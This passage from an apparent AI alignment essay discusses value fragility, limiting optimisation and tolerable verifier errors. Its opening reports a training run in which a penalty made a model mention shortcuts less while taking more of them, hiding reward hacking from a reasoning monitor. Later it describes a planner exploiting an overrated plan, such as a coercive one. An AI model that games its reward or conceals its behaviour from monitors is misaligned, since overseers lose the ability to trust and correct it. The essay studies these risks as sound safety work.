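Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused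 the model to mention them less.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Training on a translation probably carries a similar risk, because a model could change the translated activations without changing its goal. But the effect could be smaller, since written reasoning may be easier to change than the activations a model relies on to act.

### Whether value is fragile

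Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in reliable detail. For example, beings who shared every human value except a dislike of boredom might use their resources to repeat one perfect experience. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports this view under its assumptions. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith defines fragility more cautiously, as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation.

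One reply is that some kinds of error are harmless. *On the fragility of values* imagines an AI that maximises the correct goal plus an unwanted extra term. If the extra term can never be worth more than one unit, the AI will never sacrifice more than one unit of real value for it, and the world will still be good if one unit is a small amount. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, but that specifying them is fragile. A commenter adds that a system may produce plenty of something it isn't trying to maximise, as the modern economy does with carbon dioxide. An omitted value might survive in the same way, but only if it is a by-product of the system's goal and doesn't compete with it.

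Designers can also limit optimisation. Suppose the hospital's AI ranks a large number of plans with the heavy-tailed translation, then picks one at random from the top 1%. No kind of plan can be more than 100 times as common among its choices as among all the plans, so at most 10% of its choices are overrated plans. The average real value is about 2.4, however many plans it considers. That is well below the 4.9 available from a million plans with a perfect translation, but well above zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete goal is safe if the AI leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. An incomplete goal can also work if people keep revising it to cover what matters most at the time, as long as the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. Both remedies require someone to notice what the goal omits.

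A third reply is to use uncertainty about the translation. *From Curiosity to Caution* proves, in a simplified model, that the right penalty for uncertain rewards gives better results than choosing the highest estimate. The hospital could apply the same idea by scoring each plan with two translations and using the lower score. If both translations have the heavy-tailed error but err independently, they both overrate only one plan in a million. The plan chosen from 10,000 would then have an average value of 3.8 instead of 0.1. But translations trained on the same labels will probably share many mistakes.

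These replies work well against rare mistakes and limited searches. They are less convincing when an AI optimises without limit and the translation omits something important, because two translations can easily omit the same thing.

### Which errors a verifier can tolerate

A translation error is safest when it is small for every plan. If the translation is never wrong by more than *ε* in either direction, the plan with the highest score has a real value at most 2*ε* below that of the best plan, however many plans the AI compares. This is because the translation can overrate the chosen plan by at most *ε* and underrate the best one by at most *ε*. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, and neither do the bounds for approximate natural latents, which are also averages.

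Slightly wrong weights are often tolerable too. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of recommending content, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total value of 20. A goal that gives two attributes 10% too much weight and the other two 10% too little still achieves 19.9. Leaving two out reduces the total to 14.1. The wrong weights do little harm because raising an attribute uses up more of the limit the higher it already is, so the system has less to gain from concentrating on any one of them.

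Rare underrating does much less damage than rare overrating. If the translation underrated one plan in 1,000 by 10 or more, the AI would usually still find the best plan, and would otherwise take the next best. For example, an AI whose translation of "consent" sometimes misses real consent would pass up some acceptable plans, but if the translation sometimes counted coercion as consent, a planner could exploit the error by choosing a coercive plan.

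Random tests can't establish the largest error, so a verifier should also examine the highest-scoring plans. With the heavy-tailed error, the top score among 10,000 plans is typically around 40, while the best accurately scored plan is worth only about 4, so such a high score is itself a warning. If the translation overrated plans by only 3 or 4, the top scores would look much less suspicious, and someone would have to judge the plans without relying on the translation.
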